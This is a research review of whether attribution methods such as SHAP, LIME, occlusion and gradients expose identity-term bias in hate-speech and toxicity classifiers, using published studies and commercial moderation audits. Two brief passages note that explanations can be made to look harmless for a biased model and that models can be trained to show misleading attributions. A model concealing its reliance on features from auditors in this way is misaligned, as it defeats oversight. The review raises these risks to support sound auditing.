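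Identity terms are harder to guess in a sentence like "I hate [IDENTITY]", where many words fit. But a language model might fill the blank with the name of another group. A classifier that overreacts to every group name would then still flag the sentence, so the identity term would get a low score despite the bias.

Pham and colleagues did find a benefit from natural text for LIME, which deletes many words at once. These deletions lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. When BERT filled the gaps instead, LIME became slightly but consistently better at finding words that mattered. The researchers tested this by removing the top-scoring words from all the texts, retraining the classifier and measuring how much accuracy it lost. The new scores did not match the words people had highlighted as important any better.

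SHAP and LIME's use of unnatural text can also let someone deliberately hide a model's bias. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites research in which the two methods produced harmless-looking explanations for a biased model because they tested it on unusual inputs. This matters when auditing a classifier whose maker has a reason to conceal bias, but it is less of a concern for Balkır and colleagues, who trained their own classifiers.

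Their experiment helps check whether masking caused the SHAP miss, because they estimated necessity with both natural and masked text. Masking lowered the necessity of "Muslims" by 0.29 for Founta-abuse and by 0.31 for Davidson-abuse. Since the drops were almost equal, masking probably didn't hide a large difference between the two classifiers.

Hase and colleagues propose that developers train the classifier on incomplete texts as well as complete ones. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between most methods of removing words. However, retraining produces a new classifier, so it can't be used to explain one already in use, and customers of a commercial moderation service can't retrain the service's classifier.

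### Random sampling

*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's problems and proposed fixes, lists variation between runs on the same text as one of the main problems. KernelSHAP also uses random samples, and according to *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, the resulting variation is large enough at practical sample sizes that it needs to be measured separately.

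The problem tends to grow with length. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) ran LIME repeatedly on classifiers of event sequences. LIME's explanations agreed less from run to run when the sequences were longer. The correlation between length and stability was −0.66 for a neural network and −0.16 for a tree-based classifier. SHAP was more consistent than LIME across the two classifiers. These sequences aren't text, but longer posts pose the same difficulty because they have more words to score from the same number of samples.

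HateCheck sentences are too short for random sampling to affect the scores much. A nine-word sentence has only 512 subsets of words, fewer than the roughly 2,000 runs that KernelSHAP makes by default. The grouped variant that the SHAP library normally uses for text doesn't draw random subsets, so repeated runs should give the same scores. Random sampling is therefore a poor explanation for why SHAP missed the differences, and its effect is far too small to explain the tenths missing from LIME's scores.

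Explanations can change when someone edits the text slightly, as well as between runs. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) altered 180 texts and explained a BERT sentiment classifier's outputs on them. By its measure of changes in the top-ranked word, the explanation changed in 74% of cases with LIME and 59% with occlusion. It also used occlusion to compare two BERT-type models with four large language models. On average, the five highest-ranked words overlapped by 0.60 to 0.62 for the BERT-type models and 0.85 to 0.89 for the large ones, where 1 means the same five words. A word's score in one version of a text may therefore poorly predict its score in another, particularly for the smaller classifiers where over-sensitivity is most common.

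### Averages over many sentences

Balkır and colleagues averaged SHAP scores across sentences, but in nine of the twelve cases the scores had a standard deviation between 0.17 and 0.25, so the same word often had very different scores in different sentences.

This spread makes the averages less precise, but not enough to explain why the SHAP scores missed the difference. The averages for Founta-abuse and Davidson-abuse on "Muslims" differ by 0.02. If both averages cover all 60 hateful sentences about Muslims, the margin of error on that difference is about 0.08, so the true gap is unlikely to exceed 0.10. With only 30 sentences each, the limit rises to about 0.13. Even a gap of 0.13 would be small for two classifiers that flagged 35 and 10 of the same 45 harmless sentences.

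Different patterns of scores can also have the same mean and standard deviation. A mean of 0.39 with a standard deviation of 0.25 could come from scores near 0.39 in most sentences, or from scores near 0.14 in half of them and 0.64 in the other half. In the second case, the classifier would be relying on "Muslims" much more in some templates than in others, and someone looking for bias would want to know which ones. The paper reports only means and standard deviations, so readers can't tell these cases apart.

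The averages cover only the identity term, but the scores of other words can be informative too. Balkır and colleagues show this for Founta-hate with their own necessity and sufficiency scores. In "These women disgust me so much", the word "disgust" has a necessity of 0.96. When the sentence is about Muslims instead, the necessity of "disgust" drops to 0.20, while "Muslims" has a necessity and a sufficiency of 1. The classifier's decision to flag the sentence therefore depended heavily on the hostile word when the sentence was about women, but very little when it was about Muslims.

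A low SHAP score on the hostile word would be a similar warning sign, but it wouldn't reveal every biased classifier. In "I hate women", the SHAP scores for "hate" and "women" can each be the same for a biased classifier as for a sound one.

### Explaining only hateful sentences

The SHAP and LIME averages come from hateful sentences that the classifiers correctly flagged, while the false-positive rates come from harmless ones. The averages would predict the errors only if a classifier used the identity term similarly in both. But a word's score can differ between correct flags and false positives. In *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025), which applied SHAP to a classifier of biased news sentences, the word "illegal" scored 0.35 in correct flags and 0.14 in false positives.

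It is natural to ask why a classifier flagged "I live with two Muslims", and the answer bears directly on over-sensitivity, though it may be odd to ask why an ordinary remark is not hate speech.

Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*, explained such errors directly. Their BERT classifier, trained on 4,000 English tweets, wrongly flagged "You are a smart woman" as misogynous. SHAP gave "woman" a score of 0.78, after the scores were rescaled so that their absolute values summed to 1. Removing the word lowered the classifier's probability by 0.48, which confirms that the word was the main cause of the flag.

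Their classifier also flagged "Ann is in the kitchen", with a probability of 0.53. SHAP gave "Ann" and "kitchen" the two highest scores, 0.27 each. When they changed the name to "David", the probability fell to 0.14 and the classifier no longer flagged the sentence. These few hand-written examples show that SHAP can identify the word behind a false alarm, but not how often it does so. The study didn't test LIME.

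The selection of sentences is the practical choice in the 2022 experiment most likely to have contributed to SHAP missing the difference between Founta-abuse and Davidson-abuse. In a harmless sentence, SHAP can't attribute part of the prediction to a hostile word instead of to "Muslims", so SHAP scores on the 45 harmless sentences would probably have separated the two.

### What would remain with exact scores

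More samples, a better bandwidth and more natural replacements would make the scores more accurate. A corrected set-up might raise LIME's scores from hundredths to tenths. But better estimation can't remove the ambiguity in a Shapley value, which combines a word's effect on its own with the effect of removing it. The sound and biased classifiers tie on "I hate women" even when the Shapley values are exact.

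The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much this ambiguity contributed to the SHAP miss. If SHAP scores followed sufficiency alone, a straight line fitted to the twelve cases would put Founta-abuse 0.48 above Davidson-abuse for "Muslims". If they followed the mean of masked necessity and sufficiency, which fits the SHAP scores much better, the predicted gap would be 0.20. The actual gap was 0.02, which is 0.46 less than sufficiency alone would predict. On this estimate, mixing the two effects accounts for 0.28 of that difference, or about three fifths. The remaining 0.18 could come from the mask placeholders, the SHAP library's grouping of words, or effects in longer sentences that neither necessity nor sufficiency captures. The split is approximate because the lines rest on only twelve related cases, including the two compared here.

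Users can remove the ambiguity only by changing what they measure. One option is to report the two effects separately, as Balkır and colleagues did. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* treats the effects as two ends of a scale and recommends examining the whole scale, since either end alone can miss features that are important to the model's predictions. The other option is to keep SHAP but apply it to harmless sentences, where the two effects are nearly the same.

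## Do larger tests find that attributions track unfair predictions?

Balkır and colleagues' twelve averages are a small basis for judging attribution methods. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test on thousands of real comments, with five language models and 16 variants of attribution methods, but not LIME. Within one classifier, the best methods were good at finding predictions that depended on which group a comment mentioned. KernelSHAP was poor at this, but the researchers probably gave it too few altered texts. At picking the fairest of several classifiers, no attribution method consistently did as well as measuring unfairness directly.

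### Swapping one group for another

Wang and colleagues took comments from two public datasets, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, which label each comment as toxic or not. They selected comments that mention a race (Black or white), a gender (female or male) or a religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). They left out comments with slurs, since a slur is a fair reason to call a comment toxic. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on such comments, and asked three general-purpose language models (Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, and two versions of Qwen3 with four and eight billion) whether each comment was toxic.

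They then replaced the identity terms in each comment with those of another group and ran the classifier again. The change in output is the comment's individual unfairness:

individual unfairness = | output for the original − average output for the swapped versions |

The output is the probability of the label the classifier gave the original sentence. Suppose a classifier flags "I live with two Muslims" with a probability of 0.70. Replacing "Muslims" with "Christians" changes the probability to 0.30, and replacing it with "Jews" changes it to 0.50. The swapped versions average 0.40, so the individual unfairness is 0.30. Changes in opposite directions cancel because the formula averages before it takes the difference. If the swapped versions scored 0.90 and 0.50, the unfairness would be zero, although both swaps changed the output by 0.20. This cancellation can happen only for religion, because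 the other two categories have just one alternative group.

Next, they computed attributions for the original comment and took the score on the identity term as the classifier's reliance on it. If a comment has several identity terms, the reliance is the score with the largest absolute value, with its sign kept:

reliance = the score s on an identity term for which |s| is largest

The fairness correlation is the correlation across comments between the two quantities:

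fairness correlation = Pearson correlation( reliance, individual unfairness )

Here are four invented comments about Muslims, all flagged by the same classifier, with the reliance scores from two invented methods:

| Comment | Individual unfairness | Reliance, method P | Reliance, method Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

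Method P has a fairness correlation of 0.99 and method Q has one of −0.40, even though their scores for the identity term in each comment differ only in sign. Individual unfairness has no sign, because a group name can make a prediction unfair by either raising or lowering the probability.

Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each combination of group and predicted label, then averaged the absolute values. Method Q would therefore score 0.40.

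Individual unfairness differs from the false-positive rate on HateCheck. A classifier that flags every comment that mentions a religious group treats all three groups alike, so its individual unfairness is zero no matter how many harmless comments it flags.

### Which methods found the unfair predictions

The table shows fairness correlations for comments about race in Civil Comments. Gradient methods measure how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in each of the numbers that represent a word inside the model. This gives one value per number, and the user can combine the values by taking their mean, which keeps the sign, or their overall size (the L2 norm), which doesn't.

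| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention weights | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients, size | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, size | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

On BERT, occlusion scores account for about 38% of the variation in individual unfairness (a correlation of 0.62, squared) and KernelSHAP scores for about 4%. On Qwen3-4B, the best method accounts for only about 10%. KernelSHAP's average correlation of 0.02 on that model is no better than chance, because the average uses absolute values and scores unrelated to unfairness would still average about 0.025 with four combinations of roughly 1,000 comments each.

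A modest correlation can still help find comments to inspect. Wang and colleagues split Qwen3-4B's 4,000 predictions on race in half by the size of the gradient on the identity term. Swapping the group changed the output by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the upper half and 0.09 points in the lower half. Checking only the upper half would therefore have covered about 98% of the total individual unfairness.

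Part of this success may come from detecting uncertain predictions rather than from anything specific to identity terms. When a classifier is almost certain about a comment, changing any single word hardly moves the probability, so both the attribution and the effect of a swap tend to be smaller than when it is undecided. Wang and colleagues report that raw attributions worked better than normalized ones, which fits this explanation because normalizing removes differences in overall sensitivity between comments. Ranking the same comments by the classifier's confidence alone would show how much the attributions add.

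The results were similar in several other settings, including a sentiment task and language models trained in different ways. They also held when the researchers measured the models' reliance on only a few pronouns, such as "he" and "her", while still measuring unfairness with 222 words per gender. So the method doesn't require a complete list of identity terms, at least for gender.

Asking a language model whether it was biased worked less well. Qwen3-4B labeled 86 of its 4,000 answers about race as influenced by stereotypes, but swapping the group changed those answers by only 0.07 points on average, compared with 2.59 points for the rest. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model, did better at classifying the same answers. Swapping the group changed the 399 it labeled biased by 4.42 points on average and the rest by 2.35, which is still a much weaker separation than the gradient scores gave.

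A model's stated reasons can be more informative when compared across versions of a sentence that name different groups. Wang and Song did this with HateCheck sentences. One of their four models, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful sentences about women in 30 templates that it classified correctly for other groups. In 22 of them, it either denied that the sentence about women targeted a group or called the hostility personal, but cited protected status when the same sentence named another group. Overall, changing the group changed Hy4's verdict in 10.5% of the hateful templates, compared with 6.2%, 2.2% and 0.9% for the other three models.

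### Why KernelSHAP did so poorly

Wang and colleagues say the mean-based gradient scores did poorly because they are signed. A signed score can get the direction of a word's effect wrong even when a score that measures only size does well. KernelSHAP's scores are also signed, which could have lowered its correlation. But occlusion scores are signed too, and removing their signs changed the correlation only slightly, from 0.62 to 0.66 on BERT and from 0.27 to 0.26 on Qwen3-4B. Signs alone are therefore unlikely to explain why KernelSHAP did so much worse than occlusion.

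A better explanation is that KernelSHAP used too few altered texts. Occlusion runs the classifier about once per token. On BERT, it took 0.330 seconds per comment, while KernelSHAP took 0.138. If each run took about the same time, KernelSHAP ran the classifier fewer than half as many times as there were tokens. On Qwen3-4B, the times were 4.204 and 1.374 seconds, a ratio of about a third.

KernelSHAP's linear model has one coefficient per token, so 25 outputs are too few to determine the coefficients for a 60-token text. Infinitely many sets of scores fit those outputs exactly, and the set the software returns depends on which altered texts it drew.

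Wang and colleagues computed these scores with Captum, a software library for explaining neural networks. Captum's documentation for *KernelShap* lists the default number of samples as 25 in one place and 50 in another, but the source code uses 25. Two of those are always the full text and the empty text, and the other 23 are random. The paper doesn't give the number of samples, but the timings fit this default. Twenty-five runs in 0.138 seconds is about 5.5 milliseconds per run. At that speed, occlusion's 0.330 seconds would cover a comment of about 60 tokens, which is a plausible length. The SHAP library's own KernelSHAP would use 2,168 runs by default for the same comment.

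Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, measured how unreliable small samples are. They used Captum's KernelSHAP on two BERT classifiers, one for the sentiment of Yelp reviews and one for whether one sentence follows from another. For 500 texts from each task, they repeated the calculation with five random seeds and compared the resulting rankings of the tokens:

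| Samples per text | Rank correlation between runs, reviews | Rank correlation between runs, sentence pairs | Shared tokens in the top five, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.4 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 1.1 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 2.5 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 3.7 |

With 25 samples, the rankings from two runs on the same review had almost nothing in common. They were less stable for longer texts, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens.

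Random error in a score limits how strongly the score can correlate with anything else. If two runs correlate at 0.04, even a method that is right on average can reach a correlation of only about 0.2, the square root of 0.04. This limit is a rough guide, because Yang and colleagues compared different words in the same text, while the fairness correlation compares identity terms across texts. Still, noise this large could alone produce a value as low as KernelSHAP's 0.21 on BERT.

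The low scores are therefore good evidence against running KernelSHAP with few samples on long comments, though only weak evidence against Shapley values in general. They also have little bearing on the 2022 HateCheck comparison, which used short sentences and the SHAP library's defaults. A rerun with 2,168 samples would largely settle whether the small sample count caused the low scores. At 5.5 milliseconds per model run, it would take about 12 seconds per comment on BERT, or 13 hours for the 4,000 comments about race.

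Exact Shapley values might still do worse than occlusion. Individual unfairness and occlusion both change the identity term and leave the rest of the comment intact. In a 60-token comment, a Shapley value gives that comparison only 1/60 of the weight. Occlusion is closer by design to the measure used to judge both methods, so its lead over KernelSHAP may not hold in general.

### Choosing a method by its faithfulness

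Many researchers judge attribution methods by their faithfulness, meaning how well the scores reflect what the classifier relied on. One common test masks the highest-scoring tokens and measures how far the output falls. Wang and colleagues found no clear relationship between a method's faithfulness on this test and its ability to find bias.

On BERT, the most faithful method was DecompX, which traces each token's contribution through the network's layers. It scored 16.1 on the masking test and had a fairness correlation of 0.40. Attention weights scored only 4.5 but had a fairness correlation of 0.62. On Qwen3-4B, signed Integrated Gradients was among the more faithful methods, at 14.2, but its fairness correlation was 0.04.

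Calculated from the published results for 15 variants on each model, the correlation between faithfulness and fairness correlation is 0.19 for BERT and 0.47 for Qwen3-4B. With so few variants, neither value is clearly different from zero, although the second could reflect a moderate relationship. The two measures differ partly because the faithfulness test covers every token in the comment and hides the important ones, whereas the fairness correlation covers only identity terms and compares groups. A method can therefore do well on faithfulness by being right about insults, which matter most to the output, even if it is wrong about an identity term such as "Black".

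### What people could see in the scores

In practice, a person usually looks at the highlighted words and decides whether a prediction seems biased. Wang and colleagues ran a small study of this with six annotators and 48 comments about race, half classified by BERT and half by Qwen3-4B, all correctly. The annotators saw each comment with three kinds of explanation and rated, from 1 to 5, how much the prediction seemed to depend on racial bias. The researchers then compared the ratings with the individual unfairness of each prediction:

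| Explanation shown | Correlation with individual unfairness | Ease of interpretation (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.43 | 2.9 |
| Attention weights | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| Occlusion | 0.34 | 2.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Input times gradient, size | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| Input times gradient, mean | −0.08 | 2.4 |

Annotators found scores without signs easiest to interpret, but these scores were among the least useful for spotting bias. Four of the six annotators said the unsigned scores helped them more because they were less cluttered.

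The differences between methods are uncertain. If each correlation is based on 48 average ratings, the 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.64 for the best explanation and from −0.03 to 0.50 for KernelSHAP. The researchers also did not report ratings by people who saw no explanation. Annotators might have guessed some of the unfair predictions from the comments alone.

### Ranking classifiers by attribution

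All the results so far compare predictions made by the same classifier. Choosing between classifiers is a different problem, and SHAP failed at it in the HateCheck comparison, giving "Muslims" nearly the same score in two classifiers with very different error rates. Wang and colleagues tested this choice on a larger scale.

The researchers compared seven versions of each encoder model, BERT and RoBERTa: the ordinary one and six trained with different methods for reducing bias. For each prompted language model, they compared four versions with different instructions. They averaged each version's absolute reliance on identity terms over a validation set of 500 comments for race or gender, or 200 for religion. They then checked whether ranking the versions by this average gave the same order as ranking them by individual unfairness on separate test comments. As a baseline, they ranked the versions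 by individual unfairness on the validation set.

No attribution method consistently matched the baseline. Some came close in certain cases, such as gradient size for race and religion on BERT, and occlusion for gender and religion on Qwen3-4B, but a user would have to know in advance which method suits which case. The baseline ranked the versions of the prompted models perfectly, though there are only 24 ways to order four versions and the baseline measures the same quantity as the test, on different comments. The baseline is still the relevant comparison for a buyer, because anyone who can list the identity terms to read their attributions can also swap those terms.

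Swapping also takes less computation. For 500 comments about race, it takes 1,000 runs of the classifier, one for each original and one for each swapped version. Occlusion would take about 30,000 runs if the comments average 60 tokens.

Why would scores that work within one classifier fail between classifiers? Wang and colleagues suggest that training a model to be less biased also changes how its attributions behave, so scores from different versions are no longer comparable. An invented pair of classifiers shows one way this can happen. Both get the sentence "I live with two Muslims" and its swapped versions:

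| | Muslims | Christians | Jews | Word masked | Occlusion score of "Muslims" | Individual unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier X | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Classifier Y | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Classifier X reacts strongly to mentions of every religious group, and classifier Y reacts only to mentions of Muslims. X looks twice as bad as Y when measured by reliance, but perfectly fair when measured by individual unfairness, which shows bias only in Y. The results differ because attribution compares the word with its absence, while individual unfairness compares it with the names of other groups. The two measures often rise and fall together within one classifier, but they may not across classifiers, especially if one has learned to treat all groups alike without reacting to them any less.

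X is also the more over-sensitive of the two, and it would flag more harmless sentences on HateCheck. So attributions that rank models poorly by individual unfairness might still rank them fairly well by over-sensitivity on harmless sentences.

Wang and colleagues also tried to predict gaps between groups in false-positive rates, which are closer to the HateCheck measure. Their predictor was the difference between groups in average reliance among the comments that the classifier flagged. It did no better than chance, but neither did the gaps measured on the validation set, so the result doesn't show that attributions are worse than direct measurement at predicting these gaps.

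The likely reason is that the gaps were too small to measure with so few comments. On comments about race in Civil Comments, the seven versions of BERT had false-positive gaps between 0.25 and 5.88 percentage points, and six of the seven were below 4. If two groups had 200 harmless comments each and the same true false-positive rate of 10%, the measured gap between them would have a standard error of 3 points, enough to change the ranking of most of these versions. The differences in the HateCheck comparison were far larger, so small samples mattered less there.

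Even a perfect ranking by individual unfairness could mislead a buyer who cares about false positives. One of the seven BERT versions was also trained on copies of its training comments with the groups swapped. It had by far the lowest individual unfairness for race, at 0.50 points compared with 3.17 for ordinary BERT, but the largest false-positive gap, at 5.88 points compared with 0.50 for ordinary BERT. The two measures rank it differently because the swap test changes only the group mentioned in a comment, while the gap compares different comments that mention different groups. A classifier can ignore the group and still make more errors on comments that mention one group because their topics or wording are harder to classify.

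### Do fairer models have more sensible explanations?

*On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* (Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis, 2023) tested whether fairer models base their decisions on the words that people consider relevant. It used two tasks outside hate speech. In the first, models identified the medical occupation described in a short biography, with gender as the attribute of interest. In the second, they predicted which article of the European Convention on Human Rights a court case concerned, with cases grouped by whether the defendant state was Eastern European.

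Brandl and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa with five methods meant to improve fairness and three meant to improve explanations. The explanation methods make the model choose a small part of the text and base its decision on that part alone. They defined fairness as equal performance for both groups. To judge the explanations, they measured how many of the words that people highlighted in 100 biographies were also among the model's top-ranked words. For the court cases, they used relevant paragraphs extracted by a program in place of the highlighted words.

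Fairness and agreement with these reference explanations were almost uncorrelated. In the biographies, the ordinary model had a performance gap of 2.0 points between men and women and found 52.0% of the highlighted words. The fairest version had a gap of 1.0 but found only 49.4%. In the court cases, the version with the best match (57.1%, compared with 48.8% for the ordinary model) had a slightly larger gap, 0.6 points instead of 0.2. Across all the versions in the published results, the correlation between the gap and the match is −0.05 for the nine biography versions and −0.08 for the eight court-case versions. With so few versions and mostly small gaps, a moderate relationship could have gone unnoticed.

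Brandl and colleagues did not measure attributions on identity terms in this comparison, so it doesn't test whether those attributions reveal bias. But it does count against the common practice of concluding that a model is fair because a few of its explanations look reasonable.

They also ran a control experiment where attributions on gendered words were informative. They altered the training biographies so that every nurse and psychologist was a woman and every surgeon, dentist and physician was a man. The ordinary model then got every male nurse wrong, for an F1 score of 0. The attributions reflected this, with words such as "she" and "her" counting strongly toward "nurse" and "he" counting against it. The pattern for surgeons was the reverse. When the researchers replaced gendered words and names with neutral ones, the F1 score for male nurses rose to 61.5. A bias this extreme is easy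 to see in the attribution scores, but most people would notice it from the error rates alone.

### Training a classifier to rely less on identity terms

Attributions can also serve as a training signal. Kennedy and colleagues had earlier penalized hate-speech classifiers for high attributions on group names, and Wang and colleagues tested the idea with several attribution methods. During training, they minimized

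total loss = classification loss + α × average reliance on identity terms

where α sets the strength of the penalty. They chose α by looking for a good balance of accuracy and fairness on the validation set. KernelSHAP played no part in this, because its scores are hard to differentiate, as this kind of training requires.

The penalty reduced several kinds of bias. It most consistently narrowed the gap between groups in the share of toxic comments that the classifier missed. For race on BERT, for example, using Integrated Gradients as the attribution method reduced that gap from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points, while accuracy fell by one point. Individual unfairness fell from 3.6 to 3.0 points, but the gap in false-positive rates grew from 1.0 to 3.3 points. The researchers chose α separately for each measure, so the best results on different measures may come from different classifiers.

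Combining the penalty with the swapped training comments reduced individual unfairness even further. In the best combinations, swapping one race for another changed BERT's output by no more than 0.001 percentage points on average. This may not be good for hate-speech detection, because a classifier that ignores identity terms altogether has zero individual unfairness but is under-sensitive. None of the study's fairness measures would reveal that fault, since they all compare one group with another. The risk is smaller for a classifier of toxic comments in general.

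Training with a penalty on attributions might also lower the scores without removing the bias, since earlier research has shown that models can be trained to show misleading attributions. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated their test for unfair predictions on BERT classifiers they had trained with a penalty to reduce racial bias. Occlusion and most of the size-based gradient methods detected the remaining unfair predictions about as well as before. Attention weights did much worse, particularly when the penalty had been on attention, and Integrated Gradients became less reliable after training with gradient-based penalties. Anyone checking a classifier trained this way should therefore avoid the attribution method used in its training, or swap the groups and compare the outputs.

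## Where have attributions found a bias that error rates confirmed?

Attributions have correctly identified group names as a cause of false positives, both in research classifiers and in commercial moderation services. In the best-documented cases, researchers deleted the names or swapped them for others, and the classifier's outputs changed as expected from the attributions. Other researchers have planted misleading words in the training data, so they knew in advance which words a good method should find. LIME almost always ranked a single planted word first, but it did much worse when the classifier's output depended on two words together.

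### Twenty-five group names

In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020), Kennedy, Jin and colleagues trained BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Annotators had labeled 8% of the posts as hateful. They also trained a simple classifier that gives each word one fixed weight. From its most heavily weighted words, the researchers picked 25 that identify a group, including "muslim", "jews", "gay", "black" and "women".

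To check whether BERT relied on the same words, they used a method called sampling and occlusion (SOC). Like ordinary occlusion, it masks a word and records how far the hate score falls. But it repeats this many times with different neighboring words, which a language model supplies:

SOC score = average over sampled neighbors of [ hate score with the word − hate score with the word masked ]

SOC is better suited than ordinary occlusion to finding over-sensitivity because it changes the neighboring words. Suppose a sound classifier needs both "hate" and "women" to flag "I hate women", while a biased one needs only one of those words. Ordinary occlusion gives "women" a score of 1 for the sound classifier and 0 for the biased one. If the sampled neighbors are all harmless, SOC gives it 0 for the sound classifier and 1 for the biased one, which is the same as the word's sufficiency. In practice,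 some of the neighbors may be hostile, which would make the difference less clear.

The team averaged BERT's SOC scores over 1,586 test posts. Many of the 20 highest-scoring words were slurs, but five came from the list of 25: "jews", "islam", "homosexuality", "mexican" and "muslim". "Mosques" and "muhammad" also scored highly. So did "nitrous" and "nihon", perhaps because BERT splits rare words into pieces and these two start with the same letters as a racial slur.

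For an outside check, the team collected 12,500 New York Times articles containing the 25 names in balanced numbers. They assumed that none contained hate speech outside quotations, so every flag counts as a false positive. BERT flagged 22.2% of the articles.

They then retrained BERT with a penalty on the SOC scores of the names:

total loss = classification loss + α × sum of (SOC score of each group name)²

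They also tried a penalty on ordinary occlusion scores, and a cruder fix that deletes the 25 names from all training and test texts. The table shows averages over ten training runs:

| Classifier | News articles wrongly flagged | Hateful Gab posts caught | Precision on Gab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 22.2% | 66.8% | 69.9% |
| Names deleted | 10.2% | 60.1% | 67.6% |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 16.8% | 69.0% | 70.2% |
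| SOC penalty, α = 1.0 | 9.9% | 69.4% | 64.3% |
| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 10.6% | 69.7% | 60.6% |

Deleting the names removed more than half of the false positives, which is the most direct evidence that the names caused such errors. It also made the classifier miss about 25 more of the 372 hateful test posts, because whether a post is hateful often depends on its target.

The strong SOC penalty cut false positives on news articles just as much without missing more hate speech. But precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, fell by almost six points. The published averages imply that the number of harmless Gab posts wrongly flagged rose from about 107 to about 143, out of 1,214. The weaker penalty avoided this but removed only a quarter of the false positives on news.

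The evidence is weaker for a second set of classifiers, trained on sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. Ordinary BERT trained on this data flagged 7.7% of 5,000 news articles. Deleting ten group names lowered the rate only to 7.5%, while the strong SOC penalty lowered it to 4.6%.

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the experiment with the original code. On the Gab data, their ordinary BERT flagged 29.5% of the news articles. Deleting the names lowered this to 15.7%, and the occlusion penalty lowered it to 9.8%, but the weak SOC penalty lowered it only to 25.4%. They did not report the strong SOC penalty on this data. They therefore reproduced the effect of the names, but the benefit of the more elaborate SOC method is less certain.

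Two of their conclusions don't fit their own numbers well. They count the Stormfront improvement as reproduced, although BERT with the strong SOC penalty flagged slightly more news articles than ordinary BERT (9.1% versus 8.1%). They count the recall advantage on Gab as not reproduced because their scores were lower overall, but the classifier still caught 10 percentage points more of the hateful posts with the SOC penalty than with deletion, about the same advantage as in the original.

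### SHAP on the mistakes of commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues measured the error rates of five moderation services in 2024 and then used SHAP to look for the causes. They used four datasets. Civil Comments contains long comments from news sites, and HateXplain contains short and mostly explicit posts. SBIC and ToxiGen concentrate on implicit hate speech, which avoids slurs and open insults, and much of ToxiGen is machine-written. The services wrongly flagged these shares of the harmless texts:

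| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% | 7.2% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% | 16.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 5.6% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% | 1.2% |

Perspective's rate on ToxiGen was only 1.2%, but it also missed 75.4% of the hateful texts there. Google's error rates were very high for some groups. It flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 texts about Jewish people, half of which were harmless, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

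The team ran SHAP only on the misclassified texts from HateXplain and ToxiGen. Even so, it took more than a million queries. They grouped similar words, averaged the scores and listed the five groups of words that contributed most to each service's false positives. These are the identity terms among them:

| Service | ToxiGen | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "homosexuality", "caucasian" | none |
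| Google | "mormon", "hindu" | "christians", "gay" |
| Microsoft | none | "gay", "arabic" |
| OpenAI | "gay", "chinese", "muslim", "christians" | "jews" |
| Perspective | "queer", "black" | "gay" |

Identity terms made up 16 of the 50 entries. Most of the others were slurs, insults, or words about sex or violence. Identity terms remained common further down the lists, making up 26 of Google's first 50 entries.

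SHAP is informative here because the team already knew that the flags were mistakes. A neutral remark, such as the invented sentence "I love women", contains no hostile word that could also explain the flag, so a high score on an identity term such as "gay" identifies the source of the mistake.

This reasoning works less well for other kinds of false positive. People who object to hate speech often quote it, and the quotation contains both the hostile word and the group name. SHAP divides the score between them, as it does in a hateful post. Two of the researchers read 928 false positives and judged that such counter-speech caused 6% to 9% of each service's mistakes. They put down to neutral mentions of a group 15% to 27% of the mistakes for four of the services, and 6% for Perspective. However, they used the SHAP scores to decide on the causes, so these percentages do not independently confirm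 the scores. They also judged that 2% to 13% of the supposed false positives really were hateful.

A word-swapping test provides better confirmation. The team replaced 34 terms for minorities with terms for a dominant group, such as "gay" with "straight", and compared the services' outputs. Terms for LGBTQ people raised the hate score most consistently, across all services and both sets of sentences. "Gay" raised it by 0.24 on average, which is consistent with the SHAP result for that word.

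Swap tests and error rates do not always agree. Google's service had very high false-positive rates for texts about Muslims, but swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" made little difference to its scores. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that other words, such as "Islam", may have caused the errors, although "Islam" was one of the 34 terms they swapped. Alternatively, the service may react to religious groups in general. "Christians" was among the top words in its false positives, and swapping two names that both raise the score would show no bias.

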